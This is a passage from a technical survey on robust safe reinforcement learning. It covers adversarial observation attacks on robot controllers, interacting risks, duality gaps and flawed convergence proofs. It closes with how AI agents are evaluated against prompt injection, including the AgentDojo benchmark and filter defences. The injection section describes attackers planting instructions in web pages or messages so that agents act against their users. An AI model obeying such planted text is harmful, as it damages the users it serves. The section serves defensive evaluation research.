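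Some attacks were easier to notice. On the Circle task, the reward-maximising attack cut the car's reward from 447 to 296 and the drone's from 707 to 122, which any operator would notice. This can happen because the attacker relies on learned estimates of future reward and cost, which can be wrong. The same weakness explains why the reward-maximising attack on Ant-Run caused nearly twice as much cost as the cost-maximising attack, which by definition should cause the most. Such a test therefore shows only that the worst-case cost is at least as high as the highest cost observed.

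This matters for the defence too. Liu and colleagues prove that a policy that stays within the limit under the true cost-maximising attack is safe under every attack in the set. In Car-Run, training against their version of that attack cut the cost to almost zero under both strong attacks and lowered the reward without an attack from 561 to 506. In Drone-Run, the retrained policy had a cost of 3.0 under the cost-maximising attack, which looks safe, but 13.5 under the reward-maximising one.

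Total cost can also mislead when runs differ in length. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) notes that an attack that ends a run early can lower the total while doing more damage. For example, a robot that breaks a rule on 10 percent of 200 steps has a cost of 20. If an attack makes it break the rule on half its steps and tips it over after 20 steps, the cost is 10. The paper therefore also reports violations per step and how often runs end early.

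### Attacks that build up over time

In Liu and colleagues' tests, the attacker chooses each shift separately. *TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studies disturbances that build up, such as glare that gradually pulls a car's lane detection to one side. The disturbance can change only by a limited amount at each step, but the limit rises as disturbances accumulate. The attacker looks for the action that minimizes estimated reward minus λ times estimated cost, with λ below 1, so reward and cost share a worst case.

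The TCRL training method estimates the worst cost without simulating an attacker. It computes the range of actions the policy might take if its observations were slightly wrong, assumes the most harmful of these at every step, and keeps the resulting cost estimate within the limit. It also restricts how strongly rewards at nearby steps can correlate and how abruptly their distribution can change, which is meant to stop an attacker from predicting them.

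Xu and colleagues tested a simulated ball and a car on versions of the Run and Circle tasks. This table shows the reward and cost of the policies trained with TCRL:

| Task | No attack | Shared worst case | Maximise cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 669, 0.0 | 709, 3.8 | 754, 15.6 |
| Ball-Run | 1,032, 0.0 | 1,155, 1.6 | 1,155, 6.6 |
| Car-Circle | 161, 0.0 | 177, 2.4 | 178, 7.6 |
| Car-Run | 760, 0.0 | 900, 0.2 | 862, 0.7 |

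With the limit of 5 used in Liu and colleagues' tests, all four policies pass under the shared worst case, but three fail under the attack on cost alone. This matches the pattern in the two-world example, although the comparison is not fully controlled. According to the paper, all attackers have the same bound, but its appendix gives the gradual attack a growing bound.

Under the gradual attack, TCRL had a lower cost than all three comparison methods in every task. Policies trained against a cost-maximising attack had costs of 25 and 29 in the two ball tasks, compared with 3.8 and 1.6 for TCRL. When Xu and colleagues removed the worst-case cost constraint from TCRL, its costs rose to between 4.8 and 27.6.

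However, the results give good reason to doubt that this attack was close to the worst case. It was meant to lower reward, but TCRL's reward rose in all four tasks. In Car-Run, reward rose from 760 to 900, while cost rose by only 0.2. Xu and colleagues attribute the higher reward to a defensive policy that earns more reward under attack. That may be part of the explanation, but results under an attack that raised reward are weak evidence of how the policy would perform against an effective one.

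### Conditions that are dangerous only together

Split sets fail in another way, when the safety test holds fixed a condition that the performance test varies. Let *a* = 1 if the robot carries a heavy load and *b* = 1 if the road is wet, with both equal to 0 otherwise, and suppose that

$$\text{cost} = b + 4ab$$

The safety team tests an empty robot on a wet road and reports a safety cost of 1. The performance team tests different loads on a dry road and reports only the speed. Then a customer sends out a loaded robot in the rain, and the cost is 5. Recording collisions in the performance tests would not have helped, because the load adds no cost on a dry road.

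Adding the two costs, 0 and 1, gives far too low a figure because each search varies one condition and holds the other at its easy value, and so neither includes the loaded robot on the wet road. The earlier sums, which added separate worst cases for reward and cost, were too pessimistic, but there each search covered every world.

Banks ran into the same problem. Under the Basel II rules, they held capital against market risk, such as a change in exchange rates, and against credit risk, the risk that borrowers don't repay. They calculated the two amounts separately and added them. *Does adding up of economic capital for market- and credit risk amount...* (Breuer, Jandacka and colleagues, 2010) challenged the view, held by many, that this sum must be conservative because diversification should make the total risk smaller. Both calculations use the same score, the bank's loss, but they vary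 different conditions, like the two robot tests.

The argument is easiest to follow in Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2008), *Regulatory capital for market and credit risk interaction*, the working-paper version. Let *v*(*a*, *e*) be the value of the bank's holdings, where *a* stands for credit conditions and *e* for market conditions. Starting from a reference point, let Δ<sub>c</sub> be the change in value when only *a* moves, Δ<sub>m</sub> the change when only *e* moves, and Δ<sub>v</sub> the change when both move. The error from adding the separate changes is

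$$d(a,e) = \Delta_v(a,e) - \Delta_c(a) - \Delta_m(e)$$

If *d* is negative, the true loss is larger than the sum. Suppose *v* = −*ae*, and *a* and *e* both start at 0.5. Raising only one of them to 5.5 lowers *v* by 2.5, but raising both lowers it by 30.

The error *d* is zero everywhere exactly when the holdings split into a part that depends only on credit conditions and a part that depends only on market conditions. If *d* is never negative, the summed capital is enough under any risk measure that rewards diversification. If *d* is negative in even one scenario, the summed capital is too low under at least one coherent risk measure (a standard class that includes the worst loss over a set of scenarios). The proof uses the measure that equals the loss in that one scenario.

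The main example is a loan in Swiss francs to an Austrian household that earns euros. Suppose the household owes the equivalent of 0.9 and can pay 1.5. It can still repay the loan if its ability to pay drops to 1.0, or if the franc rises and the debt grows to 1.4, but if both happen, the bank loses 0.4.

To see how much this matters, Breuer and colleagues simulated 100 such loans of €10,000 each over one year. The table shows the capital needed, in euros, when borrowers have a 2 percent chance of default. Each amount is the gap between the expected result and the average result in the given share of worst outcomes.

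| Worst outcomes | Market risk alone | Credit risk alone | Sum | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,102 | 795 | 1,897 | 2,711 |
| 1% | 1,641 | 1,523 | 3,164 | 11,201 |
| 0.1% | 2,032 | 2,257 | 4,289 | 32,568 |

In the bottom row, the bank would need 7.6 times the capital that the separate calculations suggest. The simulation is simplified, with all the loans starting and ending on the same dates. The size of the error also depends heavily on the borrowers' spare income. The table assumes that borrowers can initially pay 20 percent more than they borrowed. At 30 percent, the factor in the 1 percent row falls from 3.5 to 1.8, and at 10 percent it rises to 19.5. The sum was also too low for loans in euros, by a factor of up to 2.75, because higher interest rates make default more likely.

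Adding up risks is sometimes conservative. Hartmann, Kwast and Praet (2009), in *Towards the integrated measurement and management of market and credit risk*, describe a study of UK banking by Alessandri and Drehmann. When interest rates rise, more borrowers default, but over time banks can charge the remaining borrowers more. This income offsets part of the loss, so the sum can greatly overstate the risk over longer periods.

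Breuer and colleagues suggest that regulators could let banks keep the separate calculations if the one for market risk assumed that borrowers have little ability to pay. The robot's safety team could do the same by testing the robot on wet roads with a heavy load. This works only if the team knows which value of the fixed condition is the bad one.

Teams of robots have interactions of this kind too. Suppose two robots pass in a corridor with 10 centimetres to spare. If only one drifts 6 centimetres towards the other, they still pass safely, but if both do, they collide. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define the interaction as the change in cost when an attacker misleads several robots at once, minus the sum of the changes from misleading them one at a time. Their attack chooses the misled robots' actions jointly and assumes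 that the other robots respond as safely as they can. It caused substantially higher costs than earlier attacks while preserving the team's reward. They also prove an upper bound on the added cost. The bound grows with the square of the number of misled robots, but only in proportion to the size of the observation error. The actual added cost may grow more slowly than the bound.

### What each rule can miss

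Testing safety and performance each in its own worst case, over the same set of worlds, catches any breach within that set, because each result is a limit that holds in every world. A borrowed worst case, which tests one score in the world that is worst for the other, protects only the score used to pick the world. A shared worst case, which tests both scores in one world picked for the two together, can miss a breach of either limit.

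An evaluator can test safety and reward in separate sets of worlds without endangering the cost limit if the safety set includes every world where the system may run. The evaluator can then measure reward in the nominal world alone. The robot's safety team got into trouble because its set included no heavy loads.

All of this assumes that the search finds the true worst case, and the retrained drone shows that it may not. Testing only the extremes of a range may also miss it. Grand-Clément sets an exercise in which the worst transition probabilities lie inside the uncertainty set, not at its edge. For instance, suppose a crash requires a skid at one junction and a firm grip at the next, and skids occur independently at each junction with the same probability *p*. The chance of a crash is then *p*(1 − *p*), which is zero at *p* = 0 and *p* = 1 and highest at *p* = 0.5.

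No rule covers worlds outside the set. If the two-world example had a third world with a cost of 50 and the evaluator had left it out, every rule would give the same figures as before. If a set has a 95 percent chance of containing the true world, there is up to a 5 percent chance that the true world lies outside it, where the guarantee may fail by any amount. Liu and colleagues' set contains only altered observations, so a policy that passes their test could still be unsafe with worn brakes.

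They do prove a limit on the cost for observation errors of any size. The limit depends on how sharply the policy reacts to changes in its observations, and it can be too loose to use. Suppose a shift in the observations changes the policy's action probabilities by at most the size of the shift, and the cost per step is at most 1. With their discount factor of 0.995 and a shift of 0.05, the formula allows an extra cost of more than 160,000, although the total discounted cost cannot exceed 200.

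## Training a policy when reward and cost have different worst-case worlds

Evaluating a finished policy takes only two worst-case searches, one for the lowest reward and one for the highest cost. Training requires repeating both searches after every change to the policy and using the results to choose the next change. The standard training methods become unreliable when the two searches find different worlds, and researchers have found errors in several published proofs that they are reliable.

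### Why the standard method needs a single world

The standard method for a constrained MDP is to maximise the Lagrangian, *R* − λ(*C* − β), while adjusting λ. The learner raises λ when the policy's cost *C* is above the limit β, which gives cost more weight in the next round, and lowers λ when the cost is below the limit. In a single world, fixing λ leaves an ordinary MDP with reward *r* − λ*c* at every step, which dynamic programming solves by finding the best action in each state.

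With separate worst cases, the Lagrangian becomes

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = \min_{w \in W} R(\pi, w) \;-\; \lambda\,\Big(\max_{w' \in W} C(\pi, w') - \beta\Big)$$

and in general no single world has this return. Dynamic programming can then pick the wrong action. Suppose roadworks will send the delivery robot down street A or street B, and the robot has no say in which. Street A always brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 0. On street B the robot can drive fast, for a reward of 5 and a cost of 3, or slowly, for a reward of 2 and a cost of 1. Take λ = 1 and ignore discounting and the constant λβ.

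| Driving on street B | Reward − cost on street B | Lowest reward from the depot | Highest cost from the depot | Combined score from the depot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Slow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A robot already on street B does better by driving fast. For a robot still at the depot, planning to drive fast on B raises the highest cost but cannot raise the lowest reward, which comes from street A. Dynamic programming works backwards from the action on street B, so it selects fast driving, which is the worse plan from the depot.

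Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*, proved that no greedy, state-by-state update solves this problem for general uncertainty sets, although such updates work for robustness alone and for constraints alone. They found an exception for sets in which, with a fixed probability, an adversary replaces the nominal transition with one of its choice. For these sets, they gave an algorithm that plans over a shortened horizon.

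### The duality gap

The Lagrangian method also depends on a property called strong duality, and Ma and colleagues built the machine that works or undergoes checks to show that it can fail. The machine must have a guaranteed checking total of at least 0.2. Its best policy picks *a*<sub>1</sub> with probability *x* = 8/9 and guarantees a work total of 1.5. Checking is a credit with a floor, so the Lagrangian adds λ times the surplus above 0.2:

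$$L(x, \lambda) = \frac{1}{0.5 + 0.1875\,x} + \lambda\left(1.8 - \frac{1}{0.5 + 0.0625\,x}\right)$$

The first term is the guaranteed work, at *p* = 0.25, and the bracket is the guaranteed surplus of checking, at *p* = 0.75. If a policy meets the requirement, the bracket is not negative, so *L* is at least the policy's guaranteed work. For every λ, the maximum of *L* over all *x* is therefore an upper bound on the guaranteed work of any policy that meets the requirement. Strong duality means that the lowest of these bounds equals the most guaranteed work such a policy can achieve. Strong duality holds in an ordinary constrained MDP under mild conditions.

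For the machine, *L* is always highest at *x* = 0 or *x* = 1. It is 2 − 0.2λ at *x* = 0 and about 1.455 + 0.022λ at *x* = 1. The two lines cross at λ = 27/11, or about 2.45, where both equal about 1.509. This is the lowest bound, and the best policy achieves 1.5, so the duality gap is about 0.009.

The gap arises because the trade-off is curved. If *p* were known, work and checking would add up to 2, and the graph of one against the other would be a straight line. With separate worst cases, the graph of guaranteed work against guaranteed checking curves below the straight line joining its ends, and the Lagrangian bound follows that line. The gap is at most about 0.027 for any requirement the machine can meet, so the example proves that gaps exist but not that they are large.

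The bigger problem is that the Lagrangian leads to the wrong policy. At λ = 27/11, the best policy has *L* = 1.5, which is lower than *L* at either *x* = 0 (no checks) or *x* = 1 (more checks than necessary). A learner that maximises *L* and keeps adjusting λ would swing between those two extremes.

Ma and colleagues report a gap of 21/22 for a required checking total of 1, but no policy can guarantee more than 2/9. Their formula for the best policy gives *x* = 8, which is not a probability, and a work total of 0.5, which exceeds the supposed upper bound of −0.45. The theorem still holds, because the same formulas give a gap of 0.009 when the requirement is 0.2.

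### Flipping a coin before the start

A designer can reach the bound of 1.509 by choosing the policy at random before the machine starts, taking *x* = 1 with probability 0.9 and *x* = 0 with probability 0.1. The machine then keeps that policy permanently. Guaranteed checking is 0.9 × 2/9 = 0.2, as required. Guaranteed work is 0.9 × 1.455 + 0.1 × 2, or about 1.509.

Zhang and colleagues prove strong duality for mixtures, in which the learner draws one deterministic policy at the start of each episode. They score a mixture by averaging the worst-case scores of its members, and they assume that some mixture meets every requirement by some margin. Their result is consistent with the machine example, which only allows policies that randomise afresh at every step. In an ordinary constrained MDP, the difference between the two kinds of randomising hardly matters, because for any mixture there is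 a step-by-step policy that visits each state as often on average as the mixture does. That equivalence can fail when the worst world depends on the policy.

With the coin flip, a factory with 100 of these machines would meet the safety requirement on average, but about 10 of them would never be checked. If the requirement is meant to protect the person standing next to each machine, a gain of 0.009 in work is a poor reason to accept that.

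### Gradients that cancel

In larger problems, a learner usually improves its policy in small steps, each in the direction that raises the score fastest. In the machine example, this method can miss the best policy even when λ is fixed. At λ = 2.2, *L* falls from 1.56 at *x* = 0 to just under 1.50 near *x* = 0.73, then rises slightly to 1.503 at *x* = 1. A learner that starts at *x* = 0.8 moves to *x* = 1 and stays there, although *L* is higher at *x* = 0.

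In the 2024 paper that introduced their two-world example, Kitamura and colleagues proved that such traps can exist even at the best possible λ. Both scores in their problem are costs. At the bad policy, moving towards the better action in one state lowers the main cost in the world that is worst for it, but raises the safety cost in the other world. In the simplest version the two effects cancel exactly, so the gradient gives the learner no reason to move. Changing the action in every state at once would lower the total. The trapped policy exceeds the lowest possible total by at least

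$$\frac{3\gamma}{16\,(1-\gamma)}$$

At γ = 0.9 that is about 1.7, and each of the two costs can be at most 10. This cannot happen in an ordinary constrained MDP, because with one world and a fixed λ the problem is a standard MDP, for which gradient methods are known to find the best policy.

### Setting a target first

Kitamura and colleagues proposed to avoid adding the two scores together. Their approach uses the epigraph form, a standard rewriting of constrained problems in which the objective becomes one more constraint. For the machine, the learner picks a target *t* for guaranteed work and looks for the policy with the smallest value of

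$$\max\big\{\,t - \text{guaranteed work},\ \ 0.2 - \text{guaranteed checking}\,\big\}$$

This is the larger of the two shortfalls. If the learner can bring it to zero or below, the target is achievable and the learner tries a higher one; otherwise it tries a lower one. Starting from the range 0 to 2, it would find that 1 and then 1.5 are achievable but 1.75 is not, and further halving would close in on 1.5. The method has no λ, so the duality gap does not matter. Each step follows the gradient of whichever shortfall is larger, so the learner never has to add two gradients.

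The rewriting is correct, but the paper also claimed that small gradient steps would always find the smallest shortfall. Combined with the search over targets, this would have made the method the first algorithm guaranteed to find a nearly optimal policy for a robust constrained MDP. An erratum now withdraws that result.

The error in the proof concerns policies for which several worlds tie as the worst. Each tied world has its own gradient, and a gradient method can stop where a weighted average of these gradients is zero. The proof wrongly treats this as equivalent to one of the gradients being zero. But gradients of +1 and −1 average to zero, although neither is zero.

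Kitamura and colleagues (2026), a different team with the same lead author, then showed that this problem does occur, using an example with three states, two worlds and only one cost. The worst-case cost is 0.505 for always choosing *a*<sub>2</sub> and 0.1 for always choosing *a*<sub>1</sub>. But a small shift from *a*<sub>2</sub> towards *a*<sub>1</sub> raises the cost in at least one world, which raises the worst-case cost. A learner that starts at *a*<sub>2</sub> and takes small enough steps therefore stays stuck there. Kitamura and colleagues also found an error in another group's earlier convergence proof.

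They also proved that, if the system can start in any state, gradient steps do succeed under either of two conditions. One is that each policy has only one set of worst-case transition probabilities. The other is that, when several worlds tie as the worst for a policy, one of them is at least as bad as the rest for every action. Rectangular sets with a single cost meet the second condition, so gradient steps succeed in the ordinary robust MDP.

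When reward and cost have different worst-case worlds, both conditions may fail. The epigraph method usually ends at a policy where the two shortfalls are equal. If the shortfalls come from different worlds, those worlds tie for worst at the policy where the learner is supposed to stop. This isn't a problem for the machine because it has only one number to adjust, *x*. One shortfall rises with *x* and the other falls, so the larger of the two is lowest only where they are equal.

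Although the guarantee was withdrawn, Kitamura and colleagues had also tested the method on randomly generated problems with five constraints, averaging over 10 runs. It quickly found policies that respected the limits and had low costs, while the Lagrangian methods failed to find an acceptable policy in some settings.

### How hard the problem is

No algorithm is likely to restore the full guarantee, since even deciding whether a policy exists that meets all the limits is NP-hard. Kitamura and colleagues proved this for rectangular sets in 2026 by turning 3-SAT, a logic problem known to be NP-hard, into a robust constrained MDP.

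A 3-SAT puzzle has a list of variables, each true or false, and a list of clauses such as "*x*<sub>1</sub> is true, or *x*<sub>2</sub> is false, or *x*<sub>3</sub> is true". The question is whether some assignment satisfies every clause. The construction has four parts:

1. From the start, nature sends the system to any clause it likes.
2. At a clause, the policy moves to one of the three variables in it.
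3. At a variable, the policy chooses "true" or "false" and stays there forever.
4. Each clause has its own cost function and its own limit. The cost per step is lower if the policy's choice satisfies that clause.

The worst world for a clause's cost is the one that sends the system to that clause. At γ = 0.9, a satisfied clause has a worst-case cost of about 8.18, which equals the cost limit. If no assignment satisfies all the clauses, every policy has a worst-case cost of at least 8.55 for some clause. The problem is hard because clauses share variables, and the policy has to make the same choice at *x*<sub>1</sub> whichever clause it came from.

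This proof uses one constraint for every clause, so it needs many constraints. With a single constraint and a rectangular set, it is easy to decide whether any policy can stay within the cost limit. The learner ignores the reward and finds the policy with the lowest worst-case cost, which is an ordinary robust MDP that dynamic programming can solve. If that cost is within the limit, the policy meets the constraint. The delivery robot is an example, since its only limit is on collisions. The proof does not show how hard it is to find the policy with the best guaranteed reward under a single limit.

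The result also concerns finding a policy, not checking one. In the hard problems the proof constructs, an evaluator can still quickly compute every worst-case score of a given policy.

### Algorithms that still have guarantees

Ma and colleagues do without λ in their algorithm, which they call Rectified Robust Policy Optimization. After each update, the learner computes every worst-case score in its own world, then does one of three things:

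- If the policy breaks a limit by more than a set tolerance, the next update improves the score that is in breach.
- If the policy respects the limits but its reward has dropped below the current target by more than the tolerance, the next update improves the reward.
- Otherwise the learner records the policy and makes its reward the new target.

At the end, it returns the recorded policy with the highest reward. Older methods of this type return a random policy from the run, so their results vary more.

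The first version of the paper stated that the error shrinks towards zero as training continues. During public review, readers found a mistake in the proof, and the corrected guarantee has an extra term that training cannot remove. This term grows with *c*, the largest amount of probability that must move to turn one world's transitions into another's. For the machine, *c* is 0.5. The tolerance for breaking a limit also grows with *c*, so the guarantee is weakest when uncertainty is large and a designer most needs it.

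In a small grid world, the paper's method learned the longer, safer route to the target, while a non-robust method took a shortcut that breaks the safety limit if the floor is slippery. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, a robust method with no constraint had the highest reward but broke the energy limit. Among the methods that stayed within the limit, the paper's method had a higher reward than a robust version of the Lagrangian method.

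*A single maximum.* Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, also avoid adding scores, but they need no search over targets. Both of their scores are costs. Let *J*<sub>0</sub> be the worst-case main cost, *J*<sub>1</sub> the worst-case safety cost and *b* its limit. The learner minimises

$$\max\left\{\frac{J_0}{\lambda},\ \ J_1 - b + \xi\right\}$$

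where ξ is a safety margin and λ is now only a large number that shrinks the main cost. They assume that the best acceptable policy stays below the limit by at least ξ. Suppose that γ = 0.9, so no cost exceeds 10, and that ξ = 1. Their rule then sets λ = 20, and the argument takes three steps:

1. For the best acceptable policy, the second entry is zero or less and the first is at most 10/20, so the maximum is at most 0.5.
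2. The policy that minimises the maximum can do no worse, so its second entry is also at most 0.5. Its safety cost is therefore at least 0.5 below the limit.
3. Its first entry cannot exceed that of the best acceptable policy, so its main cost is no higher either.

The theorem assumes a positive margin ξ, but when a limit restricts how much reward the system can earn, the best policy usually meets that limit exactly. The machine's best policy has a guaranteed checking total of exactly 0.2, so ξ would be zero and the theorem would not apply. Ganguly and colleagues offer a weaker result for such cases, which allows the policy to break the limit by a small amount ε. The number of updates then grows as 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε², so halving ε takes sixteen times as many updates instead of four.

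The theorem for the case with a margin makes another demanding assumption, that every move in every world in the set is less than 1/γ times as likely as in the nominal world. At γ = 0.9, an event with a nominal probability of 10 percent must stay below about 11.1 percent. The delivery robot's surfaces are far outside this range, since a collision is ten times as likely on wet tiles as on dry pavement. At γ = 0.995, a value used in the paper's timing comparison, a probability could rise by only about half a percent of its nominal value.

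The same assumption keeps the theorem from directly contradicting the hardness proof. In the proof's construction, nature can send the system to any clause with certainty. At γ = 0.9, even two clauses would break the assumption, because the nominal world would have to give each of them a probability above 0.9.

The practical advantage of Ganguly and colleagues' method is speed. They timed it against the epigraph method on two benchmark problems. The epigraph method used 10 rounds of target-setting, with 100 policy updates in each.

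| Problem | Single maximum | Epigraph, γ = 0.9 | Epigraph, γ = 0.99 | Epigraph, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRS | 49 seconds | 191 | 229 | 301 |
| Garnet | 78 seconds | 390 | 516 | 653 |

They also point out that a binary search can go wrong if the estimates of the worst-case scores are noisy, because one mistaken step eliminates the half of the range that contains the right target.

*One opponent for both scores.* Bossens and Nitanda's 2025 method holds λ fixed while it updates its single opponent, so the recursion that failed for the robot on street B works again. The duality gap remains, and it is much larger for the machine. With one *p* for both totals, the Lagrangian is (1 − λ)*M* + 1.8λ, where *M* is the work total. The best policy is still *x* = 0 for λ below 1, which gives a bound of 2 − 0.2λ, and *x* = 1 for λ above 1, which gives a bound of about 1.778 + 0.022λ. The lowest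 bound is 1.8, at λ = 1, but no policy that always meets the requirement can guarantee more than 1.5.

The gap is therefore 0.3 instead of 0.009. Their formula still gives 1.5 because it has the designer choose the policy before the opponent chooses λ. An algorithm that first finds a good λ and then the best policy for it can report far more work than any safe policy achieves.

### Experiments with different training worlds

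In 2023, Bossens compared several choices of training world, using 20 training runs per method. Each method trained for 5,000 episodes and was then tested in altered versions of its environment. In the inventory task, a shop must restock without exceeding a purchasing limit, and the tests change customer demand. In the two navigation tasks, a robot crosses a small grid and incurs a penalty, counted as cost, for entering certain cells. The A tests vary how often a move succeeds. Test 1B adds random disturbances, and test 2B pushes the robot in a harmful direction whenever a move fails.

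The score is the penalised return used by Mankowitz and colleagues. It is the reward minus 500 for every unit by which the cost exceeds its limit, so higher is better.

| Test | Worst for reward | Worst for cost | Shared worst case | Shared, gradual opponent | Nominal world only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | −3,843.1 | −7,812.0 | 31.8 | −3,058.6 | −3,977.0 |
| Navigation 1A | −4,825.8 | −200.0 | −190.5 | −76.7 | −133.6 |
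| Navigation 1B | −4,751.3 | −735.3 | −273.9 | −71.9 | −123.5 |
| Navigation 2A | −275.7 | −30.6 | −316.8 | −48.1 | −259.1 |
| Navigation 2B | −1,825.0 | −1,259.3 | −1,451.0 | −1,437.2 | −1,681.6 |

No choice of training world did best in every test. Training in the world that is worst for cost did best in the second navigation task, where, according to Bossens, avoiding the costly cells is harder than eventually finding the goal. In test 1A, the same choice scored exactly −200.0 with no variation between runs, which was worse than training with no robustness. An episode there lasts 200 steps if the robot never reaches the goal, so a robot would get this score if it lost one point per step, stayed within the limit and never arrived.

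How the opponent learns mattered as much as the choice of world. Of the two methods that use a shared worst case, one recomputes the worst world from scratch as its estimates change, while the other starts from the nominal world and gradually makes it harder. The gradual method did far better in the first navigation task and far worse in the inventory task. Bossens attributes this to abrupt changes in the recomputed world, where one wrong estimate can send the robot to the same bad state from everywhere. In the inventory task any stock level can follow any other, so such jumps do less harm.

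Some of the largest differences may come from single runs. The score of −4,825.8 has a margin of 4,537.9. If the margins are standard errors, as in the paper's charts, one disastrous run among 20 would produce this pattern, with the other 19 averaging about −290. The same reasoning applies to test 2A, where the three scores between −259 and −317 all have margins above 200. Without one bad run each, those methods would average between about −35 and −52, close to the two leaders. A disastrous run matters a great deal for safety, but 20 runs are too few to distinguish a method that fails one time in 20 from one that fails one time in 100.

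The measure also favours methods that use a shared worst case. It trades reward against cost at a fixed rate of 500, the highest value λ could take in training, and a shared worst case prepares a policy for this kind of trade. The measure can also hide a breach of the cost limit, because a policy that exceeds the limit by 0.1 loses only 50 points, which it could recover by taking a faster route.

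None of these methods trains with separate worst cases. Mankowitz and colleagues had done so in 2020, in a comparison that made the reward robust, the cost robust, both or neither. The rest of the training can stay the same, so differences in results are easier to trace to the choice of worlds. Their method finds its two worst cases by running several simulators with different settings for one step from the current state. It doesn't need explicit transition probabilities, so it can handle complex physical systems. However, it finds the worst cases only among the simulators it runs. Bossens objects that it can run only a few, for example four, and that someone has to know which settings to vary.

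## Testing AI agents for usefulness and for resistance to attack

An AI agent is a language model that works through tools such as email, a browser or a bank account. Much of what it reads comes from other people, some of whom may be hostile. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page or a message, hoping that the agent will obey them as if they came from its user. Each possible attack is a world, and the case with no attack is another. The policy is the agent together with its filters. The reward is the share of users' tasks the agent completes, and the cost is the share of runs in which it does something harmful.

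### Two filters

Suppose a company is choosing between two filters for its agent. Filter A stops all work when it detects a possible attack. Filter B removes the suspicious text and lets the agent continue.

| | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Harm, no attack | Harm, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Filter B | 75% | 60% | 0% | 5% |

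A brochure would probably use split sets, reporting usefulness without attack and harm under attack. A would then be "80% useful, 0% harm" and B "75% useful, 5% harm", so A looks better on both measures. But anyone who can email A's agent can shut it down by sending an attack that the filter detects.

A completes more tasks than B as long as fewer than 1 task in 13 is attacked. A's vulnerability might therefore not matter much if attacks were random, but the attacker decides how often to attack, and shutting down A takes about as much effort as sending an email.

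A can still be the right choice. Under attack, B completes 60 tasks in every 100 and does harm in 5. If one harmful action is worse than losing 12 completed tasks, doing nothing is better than using B under attack, and A also does better when nobody attacks. That condition probably holds for an agent that pays invoices, because money sent to the wrong account may be impossible to recover, while an unpaid invoice can wait until an employee checks it. A would be a bad choice for watching a network for intruders, since an intruder could switch it off with a clumsy attack, or for sorting emergency calls, where stopping is itself harmful.

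According to Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection*, when Gemini finds something suspicious in content, it sometimes uses none of that content and sometimes leaves out only the suspicious part.

### What the benchmarks measure

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built a benchmark that later researchers have used and extended. It simulates four settings (office software, workplace chat, travel booking and banking) with 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Each user task meets each attacker goal from the same setting, which makes 629 test cases. In banking, for example, 16 tasks and 9 goals make 144 cases. The benchmark has three main scores:

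- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks.
- Utility under attack is the share of test cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- The targeted attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

Utility under attack and attack success come from the same runs, so they describe the same world. A program scores each run by inspecting the agent's output and the simulated inbox or bank account. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against using a second language model as the judge, because an attack that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

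They also tested several defences on GPT-4o, a leading model at the time. Two of these differ in much the same way as filters A and B. A detector aborts the run when it flags a suspected injection, while a tool filter makes the agent choose the tools it needs before it reads any untrusted text. With the tool filter, an agent that only has to summarise emails has no tool for sending them.

| GPT-4o with | User's task completed under attack | Attack success |
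|---|---|---|
| No defence | 50% | 48% |
| Detector that aborts | 21% | 8% |
| Tool filter | 56% | 7.5% |

The tool filter and the detector look equally good when judged only by attack success, but the agent completed more than two and a half times as many tasks with the tool filter. Some of the detector's losses came from false alarms, which also made the agent fail tasks when there was no attack. The tool filter doesn't stop attacks that need only the tools required for the user's task, which is the case in 17 percent of the test cases.

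A low attack success rate can also mean that the agent is weak. Command R+ carried out the attacker's goal in 1 percent of cases, but it completed only 25 percent of user tasks even without an attack. Among the stronger models, an attack could erase a large lead in task completion. Without an attack, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 78 percent of tasks and Claude 3 Opus 67 percent. Under attack, Sonnet completed 51 percent and Opus 52 percent, and the attacker succeeded three times as often against Sonnet as against Opus.

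When an agent's usefulness and safety scores come from the same world, an evaluator can work out how much usefulness is lost for extra safety. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) reports both scores under attack for versions of a small Llama model on the easiest AgentDojo tasks. An additional stage of training cut attack success from 0.91 percent to zero and utility from 31.8 to 28.2 percent. These percentages are consistent with 330 runs, in which case the training prevented 3 successful attacks and lost 12 completed tasks, or 4 tasks per attack prevented. That ratio is very rough, since both differences could easily be due to chance.

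Two of Anthropic's 2026 models resemble the two filters. In tests by the security company Reco, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 earned nearly identical safety scores, but Fable 5 returned an empty answer 61 percent of the time and Opus 4.8 only 1 percent. Opus usually declined and explained what was wrong with the request. A user who gets an empty answer may not know whether the agent encountered an attack or crashed.

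In ordinary use, by contrast, Fable 5's safeguards were triggered in under 5 percent of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which acknowledges that they sometimes catch harmless requests. This figure isn't directly comparable with Reco's, because Anthropic counted sessions in which a safeguard was triggered and a weaker model might answer instead, while Reco counted empty replies. Still, a customer who saw only Anthropic's figure would have little idea how the model behaves in a test full of attacks.

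### Who chooses the attack, and when

Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it. The easiest method is to reuse a fixed set of attacks. *SecInfer* (2025), which proposes a defence, measured both utility and attack success under the AgentDojo attack that succeeds most often against undefended models. A different attack might succeed more often against the defended model, and another might reduce its utility more.

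A fixed attack also lets the defender move last. Imagine two attacks and two filters, where each filter stops one attack completely and does nothing about the other. A designer who knows which attack is coming picks the matching filter and reports 0 percent harm. An attacker who sees the filter first picks the other attack and succeeds every time. If *H*(π, *a*) is the harm that attack *a* causes to policy π, then in general

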